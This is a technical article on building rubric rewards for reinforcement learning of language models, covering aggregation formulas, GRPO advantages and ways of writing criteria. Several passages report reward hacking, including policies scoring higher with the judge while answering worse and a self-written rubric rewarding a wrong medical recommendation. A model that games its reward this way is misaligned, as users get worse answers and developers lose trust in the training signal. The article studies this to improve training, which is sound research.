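# Building rubrics for reinforcement learning of language models: personalised criteria, training-aligned criteria and group-relative scoring

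## How a rubric becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning is a stage of language model training. The model writes answers to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. Because the policy learns only from the reward, the scoring procedure must be efficient enough to run on a very large number of answers and accurate enough that a higher reward means a better answer.

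A rubric is one way to build that procedure. It is a list of criteria, such as "states the new delivery date", for judging answers to a prompt. Each criterion usually has a weight, and a second language model, the judge, decides how well an answer meets the criteria. The word comes from schools. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the classroom rubric as a scoring guide that puts a marker's unspoken standards in writing, which makes marking more consistent and feedback easier to give.

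### Answers without an answer key

Mathematics and programming tasks can be rewarded without a rubric. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) required the model to put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed format, so that a rule could compare it with the known result, and ran the model's code against test cases. With these rewards, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. This method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

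A prompt might instead ask for an email telling a client that a project is two weeks late. Thousands of different emails would do the job, so there is no stored answer to match. An email can also be good in some ways and bad in others, such as being honest about the cause of the delay but vague about the new date. A program can count the words but can't judge whether the remedy offered is a real one. Most requests to language models are more like this email than like a competition problem, and for them a yes-or-no check on the final answer is either unavailable or nearly useless.

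*ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) compares two training runs of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, one with yes-or-no rewards for short checkable answers and one with rubric rewards from a Qwen3-32B judge. The two runs scored about the same on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (49.5 and 49.4). The rubric run scored higher on HealthBench, where models answer people's medical questions (41.5 against 36.1), and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions (54.9 against 35.6). The runs also used questions in different formats, so the rewards may not account for the whole difference.

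Before rubrics, there were two common ways to score open-ended answers. One is a learned reward model, a network trained on preference pairs (two answers to one prompt, one marked as better) to output a single number for any new answer. *DeepSeek-R1* used one for general requests and trained its helpfulness score on 66,000 pairs. It did not use such models for mathematics and code because they are prone to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward without the improvement the reward was meant to measure. Even for general requests, *DeepSeek-R1* used this reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage. The other way is to ask a judge for one overall score, say from 1 to 10. This takes no training data, but the standards behind the score are not written down, so nobody can inspect or correct them.

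A rubric states the standards for judging an answer explicitly, so the developer can read them, delete a bad one, change a weight, and see which criteria an answer failed. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han et al., 2026) calls a criterion atomic when the judge only has to decide whether an answer meets it, not how fully, and most rubrics in this field aim for that. A rubric reward is interpretable, but *Autorubric* (2026) points out that it is not verifiable in the way a programmatic check is. Even when a criterion is atomic, such as "offers a remedy", the verdict is still one model's opinion about another model's text.

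*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) comes close to directly testing whether a checklist improves a judge's scoring. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored pairs of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, once with a checklist for each instruction and once with a nearly identical prompt but no checklist. The smaller model then learned from the resulting preference pairs. Its score on InFoBench, a test of detailed instructions, fell from 78.1 to 76.1 without the checklist and rose from 78.1 to 84.1 with it. This evidence has two limits. Some checklist items came with a small program that checked them exactly, which the judge without a checklist lacked, and the training method was direct preference optimisation, which learns from fixed pairs rather than fresh answers. The checklist also did not beat every learned reward model on every test. ArmoRM came close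 on InFoBench with 83.5, and Skywork did much better than the checklist on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench over using a bare 1–10 score as the reward. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B and the judge was GPT-4o-mini. HealthBench also scores answers by rubric, and GPT-4o-mini did that scoring too, so the test used the same format and judge as the reward.

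### From verdicts to one number

The training algorithm needs one number per answer, and a rubric yields several verdicts. Write the rubric for a prompt $x$ as criteria $c_1,\dots,c_K$ with weights $w_1,\dots,w_K$, and let $v_k$ be 1 if the judge finds that answer $y$ meets criterion $c_k$ and 0 if not. The usual reward is the weighted share of the rubric that the answer meets:

$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,v_k(x,y)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k}$$

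Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. They observe that a verifiable reward is the special case in which the rubric has a single criterion, with weight 1, that a program can check.

Suppose the rubric for the late-project email has four criteria: A, "states the new date" (weight 3); B, "gives the cause" (weight 2); C, "offers a remedy" (weight 2); and D, "is under 150 words" (weight 1). The weights add up to 8, so an email that meets only A, B and D scores (3 + 2 + 1)/8 = 0.75.

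Some rubrics also contain criteria for things an answer should avoid, and papers score these differently. For example, a criterion E, "blames a named colleague", could have weight −2. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds two points if the email avoids the fault and divides the total by the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 10. The email above then scores 0.8 if it blames nobody and 0.6 if it does blame a colleague. The formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) subtracts two points if the fault occurs, divides by the sum of the positive weights alone and sets negative scores to zero, which gives 0.75 and 0.5. Gunjal and colleagues word such criteria positively ("avoids blaming"), so they don't need a rule for negative weights.

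In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one score. Gunjal and colleagues give the judge the request, the answer and the full rubric, and instruct it to consider all the items together. The judge returns an integer from 1 to 10, which they rescale to between 0 and 1. With this method, nobody has to choose numerical weights, and one call to the judge replaces several, but the reward doesn't show which criteria the answer failed.

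The choice matters because a sum lets a response make up for missing one criterion by meeting others. An email that gives the cause, offers a remedy and stays short but never mentions the new date earns 5/8, or 0.625. An email that only states the date and stays short earns 0.5, even though the client would probably rather have the date.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured this effect by training Qwen3-4B on medical prompts, with three runs per condition and Doubao-mini as the training judge. It kept the wording of the criteria fixed while changing how they were combined. A different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then scored the answers on criteria that physicians had written and that training had not used. The untrained model scored 54.1. Training on the weighted sum lowered the score to 26.0, and training on a single score for the whole list lowered it to 36.7. A variant that rewarded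 a group of criteria only when an answer met all of them scored 34.9. The way verdicts are combined therefore accounts for a good part of the drop, but no variant matched the untrained model, and on science prompts the same changes recovered at most 3.2 points.

Gunjal and colleagues also got their best results from implicit aggregation. Explicit aggregation is still more common, and it has the advantage of giving a separate verdict on each criterion, which a method needs if it reweights or rescales criteria individually.

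### Group relative policy optimisation

Most of this work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), to update the policy from these rewards. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network to predict the expected reward for a prompt and reinforces answers that score above the prediction. GRPO replaces this network's prediction with the average reward of several answers the policy gives to the same prompt.

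The answers that the policy samples for one prompt in one training step form a group. Group sizes vary: 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1* and *Rubrics as Rewards*, 8 in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The judge scores each of the $G$ answers, which gives rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, and GRPO computes for each answer a signed number, the advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

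The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, and the effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero. Li and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero when all the rewards in a group are equal.

Suppose the policy writes four emails and the judge returns these verdicts:

| Answer | A: new date (3) | B: cause (2) | C: remedy (2) | D: under 150 words (1) | Reward | Advantage |
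|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | met | met | not met | met | 0.75 | +1.51 |
| 2 | met | not met | not met | met | 0.5 | −0.90 |
| 3 | met | met | not met | not met | 0.625 | +0.30 |
| 4 | met | not met | not met | met | 0.5 | −0.90 |

The mean reward is 0.594 and the standard deviation is 0.104 (dividing the sum of squared deviations by four, not three). Answer 1 is 0.156, or 1.51 standard deviations, above the mean. Answer 3 is slightly above the mean even though it is too long, because giving the cause has more weight than keeping to the length limit.

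The update then works on tokens, the words and pieces of words from which the model builds its text. Every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage. The greeting in answer 1 gets +1.51, and so does the sentence that explains the cause: the policy never learns which sentence earned the points, and only over many groups does it become apparent that emails with a cause in them do better. For each token $t$ of answer $i$, GRPO compares the token's probability under the policy as it now stands with its probability when the policy wrote the answer. With $\rho_{i,t}$ for the ratio of the two, the quantity to maximise is

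$$\min\bigl(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\bigr)$$

averaged over tokens and answers. The clipping limits the size of a step. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, raising a token's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain. *DeepSeekMath* also subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from a reference copy of itself; some later work, including *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, leaves it out by default. After the update the policy writes fresh answers and the loop starts again.

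An advantage measures only how good an answer is relative to the others in its group. If the other three emails had met all four criteria, answer 1 would have kept its reward of 0.75 but received an advantage of −1.73. Shifting or rescaling all the rewards in a group in the same way doesn't change the advantages. Dividing by the total weight therefore makes no difference here, since raw scores of 6, 4, 5 and 4 points give the same advantages as the rewards in the table. For the same reason, the two conventions for negative criteria lead to identical training unless a reward falls below zero and the cut-off applies.

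Criteria A and C hold 5 of the 8 weight points but do not affect the ranking in this group. All four emails state the new date, so A adds 0.375 to every reward, and none offers a remedy, so C adds nothing to any. The developer gave the new date the highest weight because it matters most to the client, yet the whole difference between +1.51 and −0.90 comes from criterion B (the cause), and the difference between +1.51 and +0.30 comes from criterion D (the word limit).

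A variant of the algorithm called Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation to reduce a bias, according to *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Without that division, the advantages in the example would be +0.156, −0.094, +0.031 and −0.094. The total weight of the rubric would then matter, because a rubric full of criteria that don't distinguish between the responses would shrink every advantage in the group.

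### Three decisions

The description so far doesn't cover where A, B, C and D came from, whether they should change, or how the judge should apply them.

The four criteria in the example are general enough that most people would accept them for most clients. A personalised rubric depends on the user as well as the prompt. For example, one account manager may want every late notice to open with an apology, while another may have a client who finds apologies irritating. *The Rules of the Game* lists personalisation as one of the field's open questions.

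Rubrics also differ in whether they change during training. A developer writes a fixed rubric before training and leaves it unchanged. In a training-aligned rubric, a person or program chooses criteria or weights for the signal they give the current policy. In the example, that might mean shifting weight away from the new date, which every email already states, or replacing "offers a remedy" with an easier step in that direction. Papers call such rubrics online, evolving, adaptive or policy-aware, among other names.

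The remaining decision is whether to score each answer on its own or relative to the others in its group. In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one answer at a time and checks it against a criterion, as in the table. In group-relative scoring, an answer's score depends on the other answers in its group, either because the judge compares them directly or because a formula normalises the scores on each criterion. This choice affects the scores that go into the reward and is separate from GRPO's later step, which always compares finished rewards within a group. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) argues for direct comparison because deciding which of two texts is better is often more natural and reliable than giving either one a calibrated mark, and because raw marks are sensitive to such things as length.

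These decisions are independent. A rubric can suit one client and never change, or apply to everybody and change at every step, and in both cases the judge can read the emails one at a time or side by side. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists systems that make different choices but all train with GRPO. *Rubrics as Rewards* gives each prompt its own rubric and sums the verdicts, the agent DR Tulu uses evolving criteria, and OpenRS adapts its criteria to a pair of answers and records a preference on each criterion. The choices can also be combined. For the late-project email, a system could infer from a manager's past edits that she always wants a remedy, detect that no answer in the group offers one, break that criterion into smaller steps, and have the judge rank the four emails on each step.

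## Writing criteria from expert knowledge, instructions and reference answers

Anyone who has written to a client could have listed the four criteria for the late-project email. But a training run needs rubrics for a thousand prompts or more, many of them in medicine or science, where few people know what a good answer should contain. A person or a model may write the rubrics, working from the prompt alone, a reference answer, a document or a web search.

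### Criteria from experts

Physicians wrote 48,562 rubric criteria for the 5,000 health conversations in HealthBench, an average of nearly ten each, according to Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*. The criteria cover areas including accuracy, communication and awareness of context.

Mehta and colleagues at the data company Surge AI describe the labour that goes into their collection of expert-written rubrics, ComplexConstraints. One expert drafts a prompt and a reference answer, then writes the rubric against that answer. A second expert reviews the result, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements. The training set has 1,000 prompts with 10 to 40 criteria each (the median is 19), so the experts wrote roughly 20,000 criteria.

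After training on about 900 of these prompts, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, Qwen3-4B met 73.4% of the criteria on held-out prompts, up from 57.9%. Its score on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, rose from 41.1% to 51.2%. These results come from a single run. No comparison run used model-written rubrics for the same prompts, so the results show that expert rubrics can work but not that experts had to write them.

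### What training demands of a criterion

An ambiguous criterion in a benchmark produces some wrong marks, but in a reward it also trains the policy to give more of the answers that benefit from the mistake. Mehta and colleagues use the same rubrics for evaluation and training, so their advice concerns choices that matter more when a rubric is used as a reward.

Rubric writers have to choose how finely to split the criteria. The usual rule is that each criterion should test one thing. Mehta and colleagues argue that following this rule literally makes the reward worse, because confidently wrong answers can then earn partial credit. They aim for the smallest unit that is still meaningful, which they call "maximum viable atomicity". They give no worked example, but the email can provide one.

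Suppose the manager's request gives 3 March as the original delivery date, so a two-week delay means 17 March. Criterion A, "states the new date", is then a bad criterion, since an email that promises 10 March meets it. A developer might try to fix it by splitting it into three:

- gives a calendar date for delivery
- makes clear that this date replaces 3 March
- gives the date as 17 March

An email that promises 10 March meets two of the three criteria, while one that promises to confirm the date tomorrow meets none. If the emails are otherwise equal, GRPO reinforces the false promise over the honest delay, although a client who plans around 10 March is worse off. A better fix is a single criterion: "States that delivery moves from 3 March to 17 March." Both emails fail it, so the false promise no longer scores higher.

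The repaired criterion also contains the right answer, so the judge doesn't have to work it out. Mehta and colleagues recommend this for all factual criteria. They then test each criterion on the judge. The criterion's writer grades a reference answer by hand and checks that the judge agrees, then edits the answer to reverse the correct verdict and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. For the email, that could mean changing 17 March to 18 March. In one case, a criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the judge counted the words "his heart" as a violation. The judge gave the right verdicts once the writer defined alliteration as the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds.

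Splitting criteria too little also causes problems. If every email in a group gets the date wrong, the repaired criterion doesn't help distinguish between them. Mehta and colleagues want an answer that meets 28 of 30 criteria to score clearly higher than one that meets 15, and they split criteria that are too broad for the judge to grade reliably.

Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, add a statistical argument for having more criteria. Suppose the judge's error on each criterion is independent of its other errors, averages zero and has variance $\tau^2$. The error in the weighted reward then has variance

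$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}},\qquad M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_k w_k\right)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

For the email's weights of 3, 2, 2 and 1, $M_{\text{eff}}$ is 64/18, or about 3.6, so the four criteria average out noise almost as well as four equally weighted ones would. Averaging helps less with the three fragments of the date criterion, because a judge that misreads the date will probably make related errors on all of them.

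A reasonable test is whether the client would value the part on its own. For example, the cause of the delay is useful without a remedy, but a wrong calendar date is useless. ComplexConstraints provides no direct experimental support for this advice, because Mehta and colleagues did not train on finer and coarser versions of the same rubrics.

They also advise rubric writers to base criteria on what the user is trying to achieve. In their example, a user reading an economics article in Spanish summarises it fluently and asks for help improving their Spanish. A rubric that takes the request at face value rewards lists of beginner vocabulary, and training on it would teach the policy to ignore context. Their rubric writers therefore read several model answers and restate what the user wants, and why, before writing any criteria. The manager's request for an email mentions only the delay, but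 she presumably also wants to keep the client, so the rubric should include "offers a remedy".

### A model and a reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues replaced the expert with a model. GPT-4o wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions, and o3-mini did the same for about 20,000 science questions. Each model saw the question and a reference answer. The authors set four requirements for a good rubric:

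- **Expert grounding:** the criteria capture the facts, reasoning steps and conclusions that an expert would require. Here the reference answer stands in for the expert.
- **Coverage:** the criteria span accuracy, completeness, style and safety, and include common mistakes.
- **Importance:** weights make a factual error cost more than clumsy wording.
- **Self-containment:** a judge can decide each criterion without outside knowledge.

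The prompt specifies 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall (a common mistake). The models wrote 7.5 criteria on average, close to the minimum.

A reference answer may supply very little of the rubric. In one published example, the question is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and the whole reference answer is that it dissolves better in ethanol. Only one of the rubric's seven criteria checks that fact. The other six come from the wording of the question or the model's own knowledge. The question also mentions "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers", and the rubric gives a weight of 4 out of 5 to explaining how immulcifiers change solubility. Rubrics like this can be made without paying an expert, but errors in the question or the reference answer carry over into the reward.

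The study compared three rubric rewards. The first applied the same four generic criteria to every prompt, with equal weights. The other two used the prompt's own rubric, one with implicit aggregation and one with explicit aggregation, which gave essential items a weight of 1.0, important items 0.7, optional items 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. The study also trained models with two rewards that used no rubric. One was a direct 1–10 Likert score, and the other was a 1–10 score for how well the answer compared with the reference. Implicit aggregation did best overall, and the generic criteria did worse than the prompt-specific ones.

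The relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench comes from the abstract of the paper for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, in which Gunjal and colleagues also report a 7% gain over the direct score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The paper plots the scores behind these two figures in a chart, and none of its tables repeats them. The tables do give results for related experiments. In one, the authors trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others:

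| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Direct 1–10 score | 23.9% |
| 1–10 score against the reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |

Here, the best rubric's relative gain over the direct score is 50%. In another experiment, with rubrics for synthetic medical data and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the results were 27.9% with rubrics and 25.3% with the direct score, a relative gain of 10%. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge, they were 25.0% and 24.9%. The 31% is therefore one result from a wide range.

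The direct score is also a weak baseline. Of the 12 points between the first and last rows of the table, 7.8 came from showing the judge the reference answer, and turning that answer into a rubric added the other 4.2. A rubric written without the reference answer was only 0.3 points better than comparing answers with the reference.

The physicians' criteria did no better than the model's. Mehta and colleagues argue the opposite, citing RubricBench, a benchmark on which the same judge was about 27 points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones. Both findings can be true, because RubricBench measures how well a rubric supports judging, not how well a policy performs after training on it.

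Gunjal and colleagues also tested the rubric with parts removed. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 34.9%, which supports the coverage requirement. Removing the pitfalls did not change the score, and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. The full rubric scored 37.2% here but 35.9% in the table above, apparently in the same set-up, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

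Pitfall criteria are easy to get wrong. The explicit sum relies on positive wording, but the paper's medical prompt tells the model to begin each pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends" and give it a negative weight. One published pitfall is that the answer does not mention the risks of correcting a patient's blood acidity too quickly. If a pitfall worded this way entered the explicit sum with its weight of +0.9, an answer would score higher for omitting the warning. The pitfall in the boric acid rubric also has a negative weight, but it describes something the answer "must not" assume. Reversing every sign would therefore fix the first pitfall but break the second.

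### Making a draft harder

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, object that many rubrics are too generic, so that plausible answers and excellent ones both score near the top. They built rubrics for about 110,000 questions in three stages:

1. A model writes a draft from the question, a sample answer and a list of principles. The sample answer keeps the criteria close to what real answers contain.
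2. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, write drafts in this way, and a model merges them into one rubric, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts.
3. A model studies two of the highest-scoring answers and adds criteria for what makes an answer exceptional. For example, "Is the code correct?" might become a requirement that the code handle edge cases in time proportional to the size of the input.

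The authors trained Qwen3-14B-Base with rubrics from each stage, using gpt-oss-120B as the judge. With rubrics from a plain request to GPT-5.1, the model scored 60.9 on HealthBench. Adding the sample answer and principles raised the score to 63.8, merging raised it to 65.0, and the harder criteria raised it to 66.2. The harder criteria seem to matter more on LLMEval-Med, another medical benchmark, where they raised the score from 75.6 to 79.5. However, what appears to be the same final model scores 75.3 on that benchmark elsewhere in the paper, which would mean the harder criteria brought no gain there.

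They also rewrote the criteria for the questions in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Training on the new criteria instead of the old ones raised the HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1. Changing only the rubrics made a large difference, but the new rubrics also came from newer models. Training on rubrics from a plain request to GPT-5.1 had already reached 60.9, although with different questions, so the three stages may account for only a small part of the improvement.

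Adding pitfalls with negative weights lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. Li and colleagues attribute this to the judge's poor accuracy on negative criteria and leave these criteria out. This result and the ablation in *Rubrics as Rewards* are reasons to check negative criteria by hand before using them.

The procedure needs several calls to expensive models for each question, and the finished rubrics are also expensive to apply. Medical and writing prompts have more than 30 criteria on average, so scoring eight answers to one prompt takes over 240 verdicts from the judge each time the policy trains on that prompt.

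### Criteria from documents and searches

A reference answer may leave out most of what an expert knows. To build rubrics, Bhattarai and colleagues instead started with roughly 100,000 documents from the US Office of Scientific and Technical Information. GPT-OSS-120B summarised each document's main contribution, concepts and style of reasoning, then wrote questions and their rubrics. A final step added expected terms and advice on checking each criterion. Each rubric has 5 to 10 weighted criteria. Automatic checks discard rubrics with missing fields or too few criteria, but they can't detect a criterion based on a misreading of the document.

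During training, the policy receives only the question, while the judge, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, also receives the source passage. The judge can therefore check claims against the passage, and the policy can't copy from it. Splitting the work between two models also saves compute, because the larger model writes each rubric once and the smaller one scores 2,048 answers per training step.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 26.1% on held-out rubrics before this training and 71.7% after it. Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers from the same documents reached 41.8%. The same judge gave the rewards and the test scores, and nobody compared its verdicts with human ones, so some of the rise may come from the model learning what this judge scores highly. The results also come from a single training run.

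The results on outside benchmarks don't depend on the judge. Accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 24.2% to 32.3% on GPQA-Diamond. Bhattarai and colleagues take the GPQA-Diamond gain as a sign of better scientific reasoning. But the questions have four options, so the untrained model scored no better than guessing, and some of the gain could come from learning to answer in the expected format.

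Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, start from the question and search for the documents. A model with search tools collects facts, points of dispute and common errors in up to ten steps, with instructions not to answer the question. It then turns this evidence into equally weighted criteria. When GPT-5 or Gemini wrote the criteria, this took about four model calls per question.

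Searching can produce criteria that are factual and specific but miss the point of the question. When the question was whether artificial turf with plastic microbeads can cause permanent lung damage, part of GPT-5's rubric rewarded estimates of how much air adults and children breathe during a two-hour session. Someone worried about their lungs might not need that calculation, and a policy trained on many such criteria could learn to pad its answers with figures.

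### When the policy writes its own criteria

Mei and colleagues also had the policy search and write the criteria for its own training. They trained a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 1,000 prompts, changing only the source of the rubrics. In later rounds, the newly trained policy wrote new criteria for the same prompts.

The table shows average results for two sets of benchmarks, research tasks (ResearchQA, DeepResearchBench and LocalSearchBench) and exam questions (GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MMLU). The last two rows come from an experiment in which the policy wrote longer rubrics.

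| Source of the criteria | Research tasks | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 48.4 | 68.8 |
| Existing benchmark and dataset rubrics | 51.0 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5 | 51.3 | 69.7 |
| Gemini | 51.1 | 72.0 |
| Policy, first round | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| Policy, third round | 49.4 | 73.0 |
| Policy, first round, 25–30 criteria | 49.4 | 69.9 |
| Policy, first round, 40–50 criteria | 50.6 | 69.0 |

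The policy's own criteria produced the best exam results but hardly improved the research tasks. Mei and colleagues suggest that self-written criteria worked best on the exams because they closely match what the model is capable of and so push it harder. Their experiments don't test this, which would require measuring how often the policy meets the criteria from each source and comparing sources at equal difficulty. In one control, they restarted training from the original model with each round's criteria and got similar scores. This suggests that the later gains came from the new criteria and not from the extra training, but it doesn't show why those criteria helped.

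Two results in the table are evidence against the explanation. Gemini is a far stronger model than the policy, yet its criteria did nearly as well as the policy's own on the exam questions. When the policy wrote 25 to 30 criteria instead of 5 to 8, its exam average fell to 69.9, almost the same as with GPT-5's rubrics. Length could therefore explain much of the difference, since GPT-5's rubrics averaged 24 items by one of the paper's counts, although another count gives 11.

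The same experiment comes closest to testing how many criteria to write. Short rubrics were best for exam questions, and the longest were best for research tasks, where an answer has to cover many points. But rubrics of 15 to 25 criteria gave the worst results on both, so performance didn't change steadily with length. The differences are also small, given that each benchmark was scored on at most 400 questions.

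A policy that writes its own rubric can also reward its own mistakes. For a question about preventing strokes in a patient with an irregular heartbeat, the first-round rubric rewarded answers that recommended taking warfarin together with a newer type of blood thinner, which conflicts with standard practice. The benchmark's own rubric gave 9 points for stating that this combination, known as bridging, is unnecessary and deducted 8 for claiming that it is needed. The policy's second-round rubric corrected the error without outside help, but the policy had already trained on the first.

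Further rounds eventually hurt performance. With the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average reward rose from 0.38 in the second round to 0.66 in the fourth, but the average score on the research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7, and training collapsed in the fifth round.

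## Deriving criteria from better and worse answers

"States the new date" is a sound criterion for the late-project email, but it contributes nothing to the advantages when all four emails meet it. Criteria written from the prompt alone often have this problem, because the writer has to guess how answers will go wrong. For example, "is polite" and "mentions the delay" are reasonable criteria, but almost any email a language model writes will meet them.

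Rubrics written from the prompt alone can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o pick the better answer in pairs from JudgeBench, a test built from hard questions in areas such as mathematics and coding. GPT-4o was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% of the time with rubrics it had written from the prompts. Guessing would give 50%, so the rubrics probably often produced ties or favoured the worse answer. When GPT-4o saw eight sample answers before writing each rubric, its accuracy rose to 66.8%.

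Sample answers help because they show how answers to the same prompt differ. If one email offers the client a discount and another offers nothing, a model that reads both can write the criterion "offers a remedy", which separates them. The methods in this section prepare their rubrics or rubric generators before the policy trains, though sample answers could also come from the policy during training or from a user's own writing.

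### Criteria from preference pairs

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) contrast the two answers in a preference pair. Most of their pairs come from public datasets. For science and medical questions, they sampled answers from several open models and used two learned reward models to pick the best and the worst. The labels on those pairs therefore reflect the reward models' preferences, not people's.

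In OpenRubrics, a language model receives a prompt, two answers and a label showing which answer is preferred, and writes criteria that explain the preference. It sorts them into hard rules, which are explicit requirements in the prompt, and principles, which are general qualities of a good answer. For a prompt requesting a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs, the paragraph limit is a hard rule and originality is a principle. The judge first uses a hard rule to screen the answers. Two other 7-billion-parameter judges chose a longer answer with richer imagery, but the OpenRubrics judge rejected it for breaking the paragraph limit.

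Liu and colleagues then filter the rubrics. The same language model reads the prompt, the rubric and both answers, and predicts which answer is better. If the prediction disagrees with the label, they discard the whole rubric. This removes rubrics that favour the wrong answer, but it tests each rubric only on the pair it came from, after the rubric's writer has seen the label. A criterion can pass by describing any feature that only the preferred answer has, even if that feature didn't make the answer better. A poor criterion can also be kept because the other criteria in its rubric are good.

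Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B to write rubrics like these and another to judge with them, and called the pair Rubric-RM. The paper is inconsistent about whether the rubric generator sees the answers. Its input is only the prompt in the training formula, but includes both answers in the formula for using it. This affects how much computation the method needs, because a rubric that depends only on the prompt can be reused for every answer to that prompt.

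Rubric-RM chose the preferred answer 68.5% of the time on average across ten tests. The best competing model of similar size, RM-R1-7B, averaged 61.7%, and Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning averaged 58.9% when it wrote and applied its own rubrics. The abstract reports the 6.8-point lead over RM-R1-7B as a gain of 6.8%, and the later published version, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), reports 8.4%. These comparisons don't show how much it helps to contrast better and worse answers, because the models also differ in their base models and training data. Measuring that effect would require a second Rubric-RM, trained on rubrics whose writer had not seen the worse answer.

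The gains for trained policies were smaller. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by direct preference optimisation on pairs of its own answers, labelled by Rubric-RM, raised its score from 77.3 to 79.9 on IFEval and from 78.1 to 82.9 on InfoBench. The earlier checklist method had reached 78.6 on IFEval and 84.1 on InfoBench, although Liu and colleagues measured only 81.5 on InfoBench when they tested its released model. On HealthBench, training with Rubric-RM raised the score from 21.6 to 23.8, compared with 22.7 for training with RM-R1-7B.

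### Splitting criteria that most answers meet

Shen and colleagues compare eight answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, without preference labels. Their method, recursive rubric decomposition, starts with a draft rubric that averages 7.4 criteria. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, a model splits it into finer ones. For example, if six of eight emails meet "offers a remedy", the model might replace it with "offers a remedy at no cost to the client" and "says when the remedy takes effect". The method then applies the same test to the new criteria and can split them again.

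Two filters remove bad criteria. One discards a criterion if it favours an answer from the weak model Llama3-8B over one from GPT-4o, on the assumption that the stronger model's answer is better. The other discards a criterion that largely overlaps with an existing one. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals. By the third round, the average rubric has about 20 criteria.

The threshold for splitting is so strict that the rule splits even a criterion that half the answers meet, which separates as many pairs as any criterion can. A criterion that $k$ of the eight answers meet separates $k(8-k)$ of the 28 possible pairs, which is 16 pairs when four answers meet it and 12 when two do. The finer criteria may capture real differences, but Mehta and colleagues' warning about splitting too far applies here, because an email could get several points for the details of a remedy that the client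 doesn't want.

The final step sets the weights. If the criteria's errors have the same covariance whichever answer is better, the chance that the weighted sum picks the wrong answer has this upper bound:

$$P(\text{error})\le\exp\left(-\frac{(w^\top\mu)^2}{2\,w^\top\Sigma\,w}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ measures how strongly each criterion favours the better answer, and $\Sigma$ contains the variances and correlations of the criteria's errors. The bound is tighter when criteria are informative and looser when their errors are correlated. Measuring $\mu$ would require preference labels, so Shen and colleagues estimate only $\Sigma$, from unlabelled answers, and use a method called whitening, which sets the weights to $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. Suppose three criteria each have variance 1, the first two have a correlation of 0.8, and the third is independent.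 The weights are about 0.75, 0.75 and 1, so the first two together count for about 1.5 instead of 2.

But criteria can also be correlated because they all reflect something important. For example, a careful writer may give the new date, the cause and a remedy, all of which a careless writer leaves out. Whitening would reduce the weight of all three.

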